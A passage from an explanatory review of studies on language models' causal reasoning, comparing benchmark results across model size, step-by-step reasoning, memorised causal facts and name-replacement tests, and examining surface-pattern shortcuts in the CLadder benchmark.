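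Scores also fall steeply from one level to the next. This may be partly due to how Li and colleagues made the questions. Human annotators had already marked the causes in the passages, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the intervention and counterfactual answers, which people then edited. But human accuracy drops by less than five points across the three levels, while Gemini 3 Pro's drops by twenty, so poor question quality can't be the main reason.

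The wrong options fall into categories that show how models fail. When Gemini 3 Flash misidentified the cause, it most often chose a true but irrelevant fact from the passage. Half of its counterfactual errors were statements the passage did not support. In a small follow-up, Li and colleagues added the relevant sentences to the prompt as a separate item, and scores rose by 3 points for finding the cause, 2.5 for intervention and 4.6 for counterfactuals. Failure to use the passage therefore accounts for some of the errors, but the gains are small compared with the gap of nearly 20 points between the best models and people on counterfactuals.

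OpenAI and Google don't publish parameter counts for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so we can't use their scores to extend the size curve. These models' lead may come from size, better training data, longer reasoning or all three.

### Ten times as much training text

A model trained on more text can score lower on causal reasoning. *BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) turned 19 classic experiments with children into multiple-choice questions and tested two small models from BabyLM, a project that trains language models on roughly the amount of language a child hears. Both use the old GPT-2 design and are labeled by the number of words they were trained on, 10M and 100M, not by parameter count. On the causal structure learning task, the 10M model scored 81.82% and the 100M model 18.18%.

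Each task has only 11 questions, so these percentages correspond to 9 and 2 correct answers. If the models were equally good and the answers independent, a gap that big in either direction would appear in slightly under 1% of comparisons. But across 19 tasks, the chance of at least one such gap is up to about 16%. The answers also aren't independent, because Dhole had GPT-5.2 write one question per task and then ten variations on it. A model biased toward a certain kind of wording could therefore get nearly all eleven right or wrong together.

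The scoring adds to this problem. The procedure adds up the log-probabilities of the words in each option and picks the option with the highest total, so neither model writes an answer. Adding them up puts longer options at a disadvantage. Dhole tried to keep the options similar in length but did not require it.

Other causal tasks go the opposite way:

| Task | 10M words | 100M words |
|---|---|---|
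| Causal structure learning | 9 | 2 |
| Physical cause and effect | 7 | 11 |
| Simple counterfactuals | 2 | 7 |
| Finding which object activates a detector | 7 | 8 |
| Causal analogies | 6 | 8 |
| Counterfactual possibilities | 7 | 6 |
| Exploring when evidence is confounded | 6 | 4 |
| Changing one variable at a time | 5 | 3 |
| Total out of 88 | 49 | 49 |

The totals are equal, but they leave out a task on logical deduction from make-believe premises, on which the 10M model got 7 questions right and the 100M model got 1. Over all 19 tasks, the models differ by three questions out of 209. The top row is not good evidence of a decline in causal ability. The comparison doesn't show an improvement either, which is perhaps more surprising given ten times as much text. Two models this small, tested on so few questions, provide little evidence about data breadth.

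Differences between companies also suggest that data and training methods matter, though the evidence is messy. In CLEAR-3K, Phi-4-14B and Qwen2.5-72B both score 0.55, although Phi-4-14B has only a fifth of the parameters. But the Phi-4 models in that test are also reasoning models, so their training text may not explain the result.

### Reasoning before answering

METER better isolates the effect of reasoning by comparing two 80-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, one that answers directly and one that is a reasoning model. The reasoning version leads by less than 1 point on finding the cause, by 2.4 on intervention and by 6.1 on counterfactuals, where it scores 70.6%. The number of parameters can't explain the gap, though other differences in post-training might.

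Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps has a much less reliable effect. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's counterfactual score from 62.1% to 67.4%, but lowered GPT-4o's intervention score from 78.0% to 75.1%. In the Qwen3 family, the effect depends on size. Step-by-step prompting lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter model's intervention score from 31.3% to 24.8% and raised the 32-billion-parameter model's from 71.5% to 74.4%. The gain from size therefore looks larger with this prompting, at about 50 points between these two models instead of 40.

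Some studies compare models with people and set no correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, and *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) extended the work to more than 20. Both use a collider, a causal graph in which two independent causes share an effect. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting. The models rated 11 probabilities from 0 to 100, as 48 students had in an earlier experiment.

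Two patterns are of special interest in a collider:

- If the car won't start, learning that the battery is flat should make an empty tank less likely. This is called explaining away. People usually do it too little.
- If nobody has tried to start the car, learning about the battery should not change the probability of an empty tank. When it does, psychologists call this a Markov violation. People often commit it.

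Dettki and colleagues measure explaining away as how much less probable one cause is when the other cause is present than when it is absent, given that the effect is present. The students scored about 0.1. Most models scored much higher, and most also avoided Markov violations. In a related analysis of 30 models, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) reports explaining away in 27.

That doesn't necessarily make the models better reasoners. Dettki and colleagues summarize each set of ratings with a formula called a noisy-OR:

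P(E = 1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here b is the chance that the effect occurs without either cause, and m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes. Suppose each cause is present half the time. With strong causes (m = 0.8) and little background (b = 0.1), correct reasoning gives an explaining-away score of 0.35. With weaker causes (m = 0.5) and more background (b = 0.3), it gives only 0.12, close to the students' score. Someone who thinks cars also fail to start for other reasons should explain away less. In the fitted values, people gave more weight to causes that the question didn't mention, whereas most models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. The Markov violations are harder to justify, because the instructions presented the causes as independent.

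Step-by-step prompting made many models more consistent. Dettki and colleagues replaced the variable names with random strings in some prompts and added irrelevant sentences in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of judgments despite these changes. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was erratic when it answered directly and much steadier when it wrote out its steps. The paper compares direct with step-by-step answers, so despite its subtitle's mention of varying compute budgets, it doesn't show how causal judgments change as a reasoning model gets more time.

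Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers about separate parts of a causal graph fit together. In their problem, a host hands out candy at a party. Xinyu is happy if given at least seven candies, Ara is happy if given at least seven or if Xinyu is happy, and so on through a group of friends. The model answers yes-or-no questions about who is happy, first as things are and then supposing someone's happiness had been different.

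Maasch and colleagues use many such answers to compute the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. Xinyu's mood determines whether Ara is happy only when Ara has too few candies to be happy anyway. To affect somebody further along the chain, Xinyu's influence has to pass through every link. If two links in a simple chain each pass on the influence 60% of the time, independently, the probability for the whole chain is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If a model reasons correctly about the problem, its answers about the whole chain should give the same probability as multiplying the results for the links. Maasch and colleagues prove that this multiplication also works for more complicated graphs, provided that all influence passes through certain bottleneck variables and that causes never prevent their effects.

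The researchers tested seven models and counted a quantity as correct if at least 90% of 1,000 estimates were within 10% of the true value. Only o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was both correct and consistent. GPT-4o, shown two worked examples, did well when the researchers multiplied its estimates for the individual links, but it never got the whole chain right when estimating it directly. The other models mostly failed at both, and their errors grew with the number of people in between. Errors didn't fall steadily with model size or from one version of Llama to the next.

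Reasoning may explain o1's success, and the result fits the Qwen3-Next comparison. But o1 was also one of the newest models in the group, its size is unknown, and this was one toy problem. Maasch and colleagues meant it to demonstrate their method, not to rank models.

### Newer models and harder tasks

Newer models generally do better at a given size. In CLEAR-3K, Qwen3 models score about the same as older Qwen2.5 models with roughly four times as many parameters. Qwen3-1.7B scores 0.44 and Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.43, while Qwen3-4B scores 0.52 and Qwen2.5-14B scores 0.53. The gain could come from new training text, new post-training or both.

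The ranking of the newest models depends heavily on the task. *Stress-Testing Reasoning with Causal World Models*, presented by Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli at a symposium in January 2026, reports language models' results on CausalARC, a set of grid puzzles modelled on the ARC-AGI reasoning tests. A structural causal model written in Python generates each puzzle, so the correct answer to any intervention or counterfactual question is known. The models had to predict how a grid would have looked after a change, write a program that turns one grid into another, or identify the logical rule that links them.

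No model scored highest on every task. Grok 4 was better at predicting grids than at writing programs, while o4-mini was better at writing programs. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost perfect on the logical rules. Adding counterfactual examples to the prompt maintained or improved accuracy on counterfactual prediction for 11 of 17 models, but it rarely helped with the other two tasks. With only 13 puzzle types, small differences between models mean little. Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli ran models at maximum reasoning effort where they could, so low effort settings don't explain the low scores.

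The tests so far mostly describe the causes to the language model or rely on its prior knowledge. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether it can work out the causal model from data. Each problem has 6 to 10 variables that are either 0 or 1. Three are roots, which have no causes among the others, and a logical rule sets each remaining variable from its causes. The language model receives 8 to 11 tables of data, most of them recorded under interventions, which hold certain variables at chosen values. It must write a rule for every variable that isn't a root. A program then runs those rules under eight new interventions and compares the results with the correct ones.

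Interventions make these problems solvable. If A copies R and B copies A, the rules "B = A" and "B = R" fit ordinary data equally well. When someone sets A to 0 while R is 1, only "B = A" correctly predicts that B will be 0.

The percentages below are the share of problems in which a system's rules fitted all the tables it had seen and predicted the results of all eight new interventions. The symbolic search is a conventional program that looks directly for rules that fit the data.

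| System | Causal order given | Order hidden | Order and roots hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 29% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29% | 16% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 12% | 3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15% | 10% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Symbolic search | 60% | 54% | 56% |

Batzoglou ran these models between February and April 2026. The GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 series have all come out since, so the table doesn't show what the best models can do now.

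The symbolic search shows that 100% is not a realistic target. It found rules that fit the tables in 98% of problems with the order given, but the data sometimes allow more than one set of rules. A system can then fit everything it has seen and still get a new intervention wrong. To check whether this ambiguity explains the models' trouble, Batzoglou added data to 100 of the problems until no known alternative fitted. Every set of rules that a language model fitted to the enlarged tables then also predicted all the new interventions. In most failures, the model found no rules that fit.

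Models' answers were usually close to correct. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 got most of the arrows right, scoring 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missing and extra arrows, but it got the full set exactly right in only 28% of problems. A benchmark that scored arrows individually would have made it look much more capable.

Batzoglou concludes that the task is hard because the structure is hidden. Hiding the roots badly hurt every model, but hiding the order did not hurt GPT-5.4. In the 100 problems that appear in both forms, GPT-5.4 found rules that fit the tables 58% of the time with the order given and 62% with it hidden. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 58% to 28% when the order was hidden.

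Performance was far better when Batzoglou supplied a working causal model and asked for a different one that also fits the data, and for an experiment to distinguish them. With the order hidden, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 95% of these problems but found fitting rules from scratch in only 11% of the same cases. Reasoning from a causal model and building one from data are evidently very different skills for these systems, and a single causal score would not show the difference.

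The table can't show how much of the difference between models is due to size or reasoning effort. Most makers don't disclose parameter counts. The models answered without tools, so they couldn't run a search program. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all used medium reasoning effort. Grok 4.3 did much worse than the older Grok 4, which got 15% with the order given. That could be a real decline between versions, but a lower reasoning effort might also explain it, and Batzoglou lists no settings for Grok 4.3.

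## Recalled causal facts and the effect of removing familiar names

A model that has learned many causal facts can answer many causal questions from the variable names alone. To find out how much recall contributes, researchers have checked what models memorized, counted causal statements in training text, asked about recent events, and replaced familiar names with meaningless ones.

### Judging direction from names alone

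*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) gave models pairs of variable names and asked which variable causes the other. The pairs, such as altitude and temperature, came from the Tübingen collection of 108 pairs, a standard test for statistical methods. The language models received only the names, instead of the unlabelled measurements that statistical methods use. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT models reached up to 96% accuracy with the various prompts Kıcıman and colleagues tried. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3 and GPT-4 beat the best statistical methods on several public datasets.

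The comparison was uneven because anyone who has read about mountains can tell the answer from the names, while the measurements often fit either causal direction. Zečević and colleagues, who regard such answers as recitation, also point out that the collection's compilers don't guarantee that all its answers are correct.

Kıcıman and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's training text included the collection. Given part of a data table, GPT-4 filled in 61% of the rest. This is good evidence that the table was included, but weaker evidence about how GPT-4 answers the questions. Altitude and temperature appear together in many other documents, so a model could identify which affects the other even if it was never trained on the collection.

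In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on causal graphs from BNLearn, a widely used repository. They scored answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and extra items. Given only the name of the Alarm dataset, the model listed its variables perfectly, which nobody could do by reasoning. When it was given the variables and asked for the arrows, it scored 0.49 on Alarm and 1.00 on the small graphs Asia, Cancer and Earthquake. So a model can list a dataset's variables without reproducing its arrows accurately. A perfect score on the arrows of a small graph may also reflect only ordinary knowledge, since someone who had never seen the Cancer graph could guess that smoking leads to cancer.

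### Counting causal statements in training text

Feng and colleagues used two models whose training text is public, OLMo-7b-Instruct, trained on the Dolma corpus, and BLOOM-7b1, trained on ROOTS. For each causal relation in their tests, they counted how often it appeared in the training text, using 21 phrasings such as "X causes Y" and "Y is a result of X". Dolma has 13,652 statements that smoking causes lung cancer and 99 that lung cancer causes smoking. They sorted the relations into groups by count and compared each group's average count with the model's accuracy.

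The correlation between count and accuracy varied a lot. It was 0.85 for OLMo on six expert-made causal graphs; 0.50 for OLMo on relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge; and 0.01 for BLOOM on relations from CauseNet, a database of causal claims. Rank correlations, which use only the order of the groups, ranged from 0.6 to 0.95. Accuracy therefore tended to rise with the count, though often not in proportion to it.

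Those figures are averages over a few groups, so they don't show how well a count predicts the answer about any one relation. They are also observational, so obviousness could be a confounder. People state obvious relations more often, and those relations may be easier to judge for reasons other than how often they are stated.

Feng and colleagues dealt with this by setting the counts themselves. They invented 100 causal relations between nonexistent things with names like "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted statements of them into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on the result. Accuracy rose with the number of mentions, with a correlation of 0.97 across the four levels. When they kept 1,000 correct statements and added up to 1,000 reversed ones, OLMo's confidence in the correct direction fell. One of the 21 templates for correct statements is backward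 by mistake, but that could hardly have produced either pattern. Because the things were invented, OLMo had no background knowledge of them, so repetition alone must have produced this causal knowledge.

Models don't always answer according to a causal fact they have stored. GPT-4o accepted 87% of a sample of 100 ConceptNet relations when asked about them directly. It accepted only 35% when the question added a scenario meant to break the link, such as light rain and good drains for "rain causes flooding". OLMo's acceptance fell less, from 90% to 62%. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage.

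*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) found no benefit from exposure, but this is weak evidence that exposure doesn't help, because the models could barely do the task. Seven small models read conclusions from medical abstracts and classified each sentence as claiming a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. This required them to interpret a sentence rather than recall a fact. They did no better on sentences from their training text than on sentences published later. Their accuracy ranged from 18% to 33%, while always answering "no relationship" would have scored about 42%.

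Feng and colleagues measured repetition, not data breadth. Broader data probably adds causal knowledge because it covers more relations. Shipping manuals and farming journals, for example, describe causal relations that health leaflets never mention. Neither the repetition counts nor the results with invented words show that breadth also improves causal reasoning.

### Questions about recent news

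If a model depends on recall, it should do worse on events that happened after its training ended. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Romanou and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on causal relations between events after January 2022. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark based on this principle, CausalProbe-2024. It has 3,461 questions based on BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024. The training data of the four models tested ended between September 2021 and August 2023.

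GPT-3.5 wrote the easy and hard versions of the questions from the same articles. For the hard version, it also made up false cause-and-effect pairs as wrong options. The table compares these questions with three existing tests, COPA, e-CARE and CausalNet. COPA's text dates from before 2011 and e-CARE's from before 2020, while ChatGPT generated CausalNet's.

| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
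|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe, easy | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe, hard | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

Chi and colleagues conclude that models can do only "level-1" causal reasoning, which means retrieving causal knowledge from their parameters and the text they are given. Level 2 would mean deducing causal knowledge that is new to the model. Chi and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to how recent the material is.

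The table doesn't isolate the effect of freshness, however. The easy and hard versions are equally fresh, yet every model scores 5 to 7 points lower on the hard one, so how the questions are written can change scores by nearly as much as some of the gaps between old and new tests. The number of options also affects scores. COPA and e-CARE offer two options per question, while one version of CausalProbe must offer at least four, because up to four answers can be correct. The versions in the table probably also offer at least four.

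If a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest among n options, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/n. The e-CARE questions have two options and the easy news questions have four. Claude 3 Opus therefore has a k of 0.72 on e-CARE and 0.68 on the news questions, so its ten-point drop in accuracy becomes a four-point drop in k. The other three models have a higher k on the news questions than on e-CARE. LLaMA 2, for example, goes from 0.37 to 0.49. All four models still have a higher k on COPA than on the news questions, though the difference is slight for LLaMA 2.

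Chi and colleagues also tried to confirm that the news text was unfamiliar by measuring how improbable the least expected words in each test were to a model. LLaMA 3's score was 7.29 on the easy news questions and 12.98 on e-CARE, and they take the lower score as a sign that the news text was new to the model. But a lower score normally means that the text is more predictable to the model, so the result, if it is informative at all, suggests that the news text was more familiar than e-CARE. The publication dates are better evidence that the models had not seen the articles.

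Chi and colleagues argue from how models are designed, observing that they generate text from left to right, whereas a sentence may put an effect before its cause. This doesn't show that models can't represent causes correctly, since people also speak one word at a time and can still do so.

Srivastava and colleagues found a similar drop with scientific material. A method that asks a language model about one variable after another scored 0.93 on the old Asia graph but only 0.54 on a graph of Alzheimer's disease published after the model's training data ended. These graphs also differ in more than age. Five experts drew the Alzheimer's graph and disagreed substantially, and the final version kept any arrow that two of them supported. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1 were trained after the new graphs were published, but did not do consistently better on them. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that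 the graphs were too rare online to be memorized. The new graphs may also be harder to guess.

### Replacing names with placeholders

New material always differs from old material in more than its age. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) avoids this problem by altering existing questions. It replaces each meaningful name with a placeholder ("smoking" becomes X1 and "cancer" becomes X2) and leaves the numbers and the correct answer unchanged. A model that works only from the causal graph and the probabilities should do equally well on both versions.

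They tested 14 instruction-tuned models, five with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters and nine with 70 billion to about a trillion. The questions came from three benchmarks:

- CLadder has yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels, generated from structural causal models. Yu and Zhou used 500 questions per level.
- CRASS has 274 everyday counterfactual questions with four options each.
- e-CARE asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an everyday event. They used 1,000 questions.

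CRASS and e-CARE do not include a list of variables, so Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. The CLadder figures below cover only intervention questions.

| Test | Models | Original names | Placeholders | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | Up to 14B | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| CLadder | 70B and above | 64.2% | 57.5% | 6.7 |
| CRASS | Up to 14B | 74.8% | 47.8% | 27.0 |
| CRASS | 70B and above | 91.6% | 62.0% | 29.6 |
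| e-CARE | Up to 14B | 68.3% | 57.2% | 11.1 |
| e-CARE | 70B and above | 81.1% | 63.0% | 18.0 |

The averages for CRASS and e-CARE exclude Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer every time. Yu and Zhou conclude that current models, when asked directly, show little evidence of structural causal reasoning once familiar names are removed.

Several details support recall as the explanation for the drop in accuracy on CLadder when familiar names are replaced. Among the smaller models, accuracy fell most, by 10.7 points, on questions about whether a treatment affects an outcome, which most resemble claims that people write down. It fell by only 4.8 points on questions about backdoor adjustment. By topic, accuracy fell by 21.3 points on vaccines and 12.1 on smoking, but rose by 8.8 on water. Replacing words in CLadder questions that already used made-up ones made almost no difference.

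Other details are less convincing than they look. The smaller models' accuracy on association questions barely changed, which Yu and Zhou take as proof that placeholders don't make questions harder in general. But these models scored 50.8% on the original questions, which is near chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The same applies to the made-up words, where the models were near chance with or without placeholders. The explanation by topic also seems partly post hoc, since penguins had one of the largest drops, at 18.5 points, and few people have strong beliefs about what penguins cause.

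### What a missing name takes away

A drop in accuracy after familiar names are removed shows missing reasoning only if the altered question still has an answer. In the earlier example, severity, treatment and recovery could be renamed X1, X2 and X3 while the arrows and all the recovery rates stayed the same. The chance of recovery if everyone got the treatment would still be 0.65. A model that answered correctly with the medical names and incorrectly without them must have been using something other than the stated problem.

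Everyday questions are different because their answers depend on what the nouns mean. Suppose a man drops an egg on a stone floor, and the question is what would have happened if he had dropped it on a pillow. Answering requires knowing that eggs are fragile and pillows are soft. With every noun replaced, an X1 drops an X2 on an X3 and the question is about an X4, which a person couldn't answer either. The large drops on CRASS and e-CARE therefore mostly show that the replaced nouns contained necessary information. Yu and Zhou did not test people on the altered questions. They found that on e-CARE, models lost 21% of their correct answers when a question had at most two nouns to replace and 37% when it had eight or more, as one would expect if each replacement removed some information.

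A better control for everyday knowledge would reword the names but keep their meaning. *DMCD* (2026), in which a language model proposes a causal graph from descriptions of the variables, includes a test of this kind. With more neutral descriptions, the graphs became noticeably worse only for two datasets about message activity in computer middleware, where the scores fell from 0.42 to 0.33 and from 0.61 to 0.49.

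CLadder should be a clean test of removing names, because its questions are meant to include all the information needed to answer them. Yu and Zhou state that the causal graph is still present after the names are replaced, but the three altered questions they print give probabilities without describing any of the graph's arrows. The placeholder numbering starts with the first words printed, which suggests that the models saw no earlier description either. If so, the original names were the only clue to the graph in these questions too.

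The printed examples also have more basic faults. In one, freckles become X3 where the probabilities are given, but the final question asks about X2. In another, "drinking coffee" becomes "X2 coffee" while "drink coffee" is unchanged, so it is no longer clear that the two phrases refer to the same thing. Yu and Zhou chose these examples because the model's confidence fell the most, so they are probably worse than average, and the paper acknowledges some ungrammatical phrases. But an unknown part of the 7.6 points may come from errors in the questions.

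The models also had to answer yes or no immediately. A backdoor adjustment takes several multiplications and an addition, and most people couldn't do one reliably without writing anything down. After Yu and Zhou showed Qwen2.5-14B five solved questions, it got 72.2% of the placeholder questions right, compared with 64.0% with real names and no examples. The other four small models did not benefit in this way. Caliper therefore gives reasonable evidence that recalled facts make quick answers on CLadder more accurate, but much weaker evidence about what models can work out.

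Kasetty and colleagues ran a simpler test that avoids most of these problems. They gave models every arrow in a causal graph of two or three variables, named with random letters, and asked whether one variable would still affect another after an intervention that directly set the value of a variable. For example, if A causes B and someone sets B directly, changes in A no longer affect B. A model got credit only if it was right about the link both before and after the intervention. GPT-4-turbo scored at least 93% in all eight versions of the task, GPT-3.5 scored between 36% and 87%, and LLaMA 2 scored between 16% and 69%.

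They also used pairs from the Tübingen collection to check whether known facts interfered with the answers. A model that relied on recalled facts about altitude and temperature would do worse when an intervention broke that link than when it broke a link between two random letters. In the two-variable task, GPT-4o scored 100% with letters and 93% with known pairs, a difference of one question out of 15. It did worst, at 73%, with real names that have no known connection. These problems are easy and require no arithmetic, but recall can't explain success on graphs made of random letters.

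### Whether larger models depend less on names

Yu and Zhou report that going from 14 to 671 billion parameters doesn't close the gap, which is correct when it is measured in points. But larger models start from higher scores, so they can lose more points, and they still do better than smaller models on all three tests after the names are removed. A fairer measure is the share of a model's lead over guessing that it loses without the names. This share falls from 64% in the smaller group to 47% in the larger group on CLadder, from 54% to 44% on CRASS, and only from 61% to 58% on e-CARE.

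The groups mix models from different companies, so comparisons within a model family are more informative. The next table shows results on the CLadder intervention questions, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.8% | 52.0% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.0% | 55.4% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.2% | 63.0% | 29% |
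| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% | 53.6% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.6% | 60.8% | 48% |
| Hermes 3 405B | 66.0% | 66.8% | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 65.0% | 54.8% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 685B | 60.6% | 50.8% | 92% |

Larger Qwen2.5 models depend less on names, as does the larger of the two Llama models. Hermes 3, which another developer trained from the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, doesn't depend on names here, though its different post-training may be the reason. The DeepSeek models are among the largest and depend on names heavily, so size alone doesn't remove the dependence. With 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so any single share in the last column is rough. The rise from 52% to 63% on placeholders in Qwen2.5 is too large to be due to chance alone.

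Larger models also recall more. In Feng and colleagues' tests of causal direction on ConceptNet, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 73% at 8 billion parameters to 84% at 70 billion. The smaller Llama 3 also beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored 69%, so newer training made up for a large difference in size.

Reasoning before answering seems to reduce a model's dependence on familiar names more reliably than greater size does. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3. In Yu and Zhou's test, replacing names with placeholders lowered R1's score by 3.2 points on CLadder and 15.7 on CRASS, while V3's fell by 10.2 and 32.1. On e-CARE the drops were similar, at 15.1 points for R1 and 16.5 for V3. About a fifth of R1's outputs contained no usable answer, so its figures are less certain than the others.

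In *CausalEval* (2024), a comparison of models across nine causal tests, R1 scores 92% on CLadder and V3 scores 62%. On e-CARE they score 84% and 83%, and on CRASS both score 95%. The advantage of reasoning is largest where the test requires calculation, and almost absent where everyday knowledge is enough. But it doesn't extend to every abstract problem. On Corr2Cause, which tests what models can infer about causes from a set of correlations, R1 scores 38 and V3 scores 35.

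## Shortcuts in generated causal benchmarks

DeepSeek-R1's 92% on CLadder is evidence of causal reasoning only if CLadder's questions require causal reasoning. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, an audit published in October 2026, Clarke, Karn and colleagues show that many answers can be predicted from surface patterns. They conclude that language models have probably learned those patterns. The patterns exist, but it is much less certain that current models depend on them, especially models that reason before answering.

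### How CLadder writes a question

Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023 as both a question generator and ready-made question sets. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question starts from a causal graph whose variables are either true or false. A solver computes the correct answer from the graph and its probabilities, and a template turns the problem into English. For the severity example, the text would state which variables affect which, list the recovery rates and the share of severe cases, and ask whether treatment increases the chance of recovery. The solver would compare 0.65 with 0.55, so the stored answer would be yes.

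There are ten types of question. The examples below are paraphrases in medical terms.

| Type | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Marginal | Is recovery more likely than not, over all patients? |
| Correlation | Is recovery more common among treated patients? |
| Explaining away | Among people with a symptom, does having one cause of it make another cause less likely? |
| Collider bias | Two causes correlate among people who have their shared effect. Does one affect the other? |
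| Average treatment effect | Would treating everyone raise the chance of recovery? |
| Backdoor adjustment | Should one compare patients overall, or separately at each level of severity? |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | Would the treated patients have been less likely to recover without it? |
| Natural direct effect | Does the drug affect recovery apart from its effect on blood pressure? |
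| Natural indirect effect | Does the drug affect recovery through blood pressure? |
| Deterministic counterfactual | Under fixed rules with no chance involved, would the outcome have occurred if one event had not? |

The program can write new questions at any time, so a model can't have memorized their answers. But every new set uses the same templates and ways of choosing numbers, which a model could learn.

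### Scores since 2023

The original CLadder paper reported 52.2% accuracy for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026). Guessing would score about 50%. Clarke and colleagues used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions and tested a series of OpenAI models on them.

| Model | Answering directly | With medium reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
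| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0% | |
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.8% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

The rise in scores doesn't show that causal reasoning emerges from scale, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the models' sizes and much of the rise comes from reasoning before answering. Reasoning adds 15 points to GPT-5.2's score, while GPT-5.6 Sol's direct answers beat those of the 2023 GPT-4 by 13 points. GPT-5.6 Luna is also newer than GPT-4 but scores lower when answering directly, at 66.7%.

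### Answers that the first two numbers give away

Many questions about average treatment effects begin by giving the probability of the outcome without the cause, then with it. Clarke and colleagues found that comparing these two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer nearly every time. This works even when the question goes on to list as many as seven probabilities.

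The severity example shows how this can happen. Suppose a question lists the mild patients first, with 80% recovering untreated and 90% treated. Comparing these two numbers gives the correct answer, yes, but ignores the severe patients. The comparison would fail if the treatment cut recovery among severe patients from 60% to 30%. Treating everyone would then lower overall recovery from 70% to 60%, but the comparison would still give yes. CLadder evidently contains few questions like that.

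Collider-bias questions are even easier to guess. The answer is always no if the question asks whether one cause affects the other, and always yes if it asks whether the cause does *not* affect the other. The program computes a correlation and includes it in the question, but the stored answer never depends on it.

Clarke and colleagues also list a pattern that is actually sound causal reasoning. If X and Y are the two causes in a collider, X can't affect Y, whatever the probabilities are, so a model can get the right answer from the graph alone.

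To measure how well surface patterns alone predict the answers, the researchers trained a random forest, a set of many small decision trees that vote on the answer. Its inputs were the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, some comparisons and products of these, and the presence of words such as "increase" and "or". None of these inputs described the causal graph. The forest scored 87% on questions held out from its training.

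They also fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which had scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 example questions and above 94% after 16,000. Clarke and colleagues argue that the models would not have improved at such similar rates if they had been learning to reason. This is weak evidence by itself, since small and large models might also learn an easy calculation equally fast. But the training rewarded only the final answer, with no written steps, and a 3-billion-parameter model that answers immediately is more likely to be comparing two numbers than adjusting for confounders.

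An earlier check had been more favorable to CLadder. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, tried to predict the answers to 19 benchmarks from word counts, pairs of neighboring words and measures of readability. They scored the predictions by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction:

κ = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

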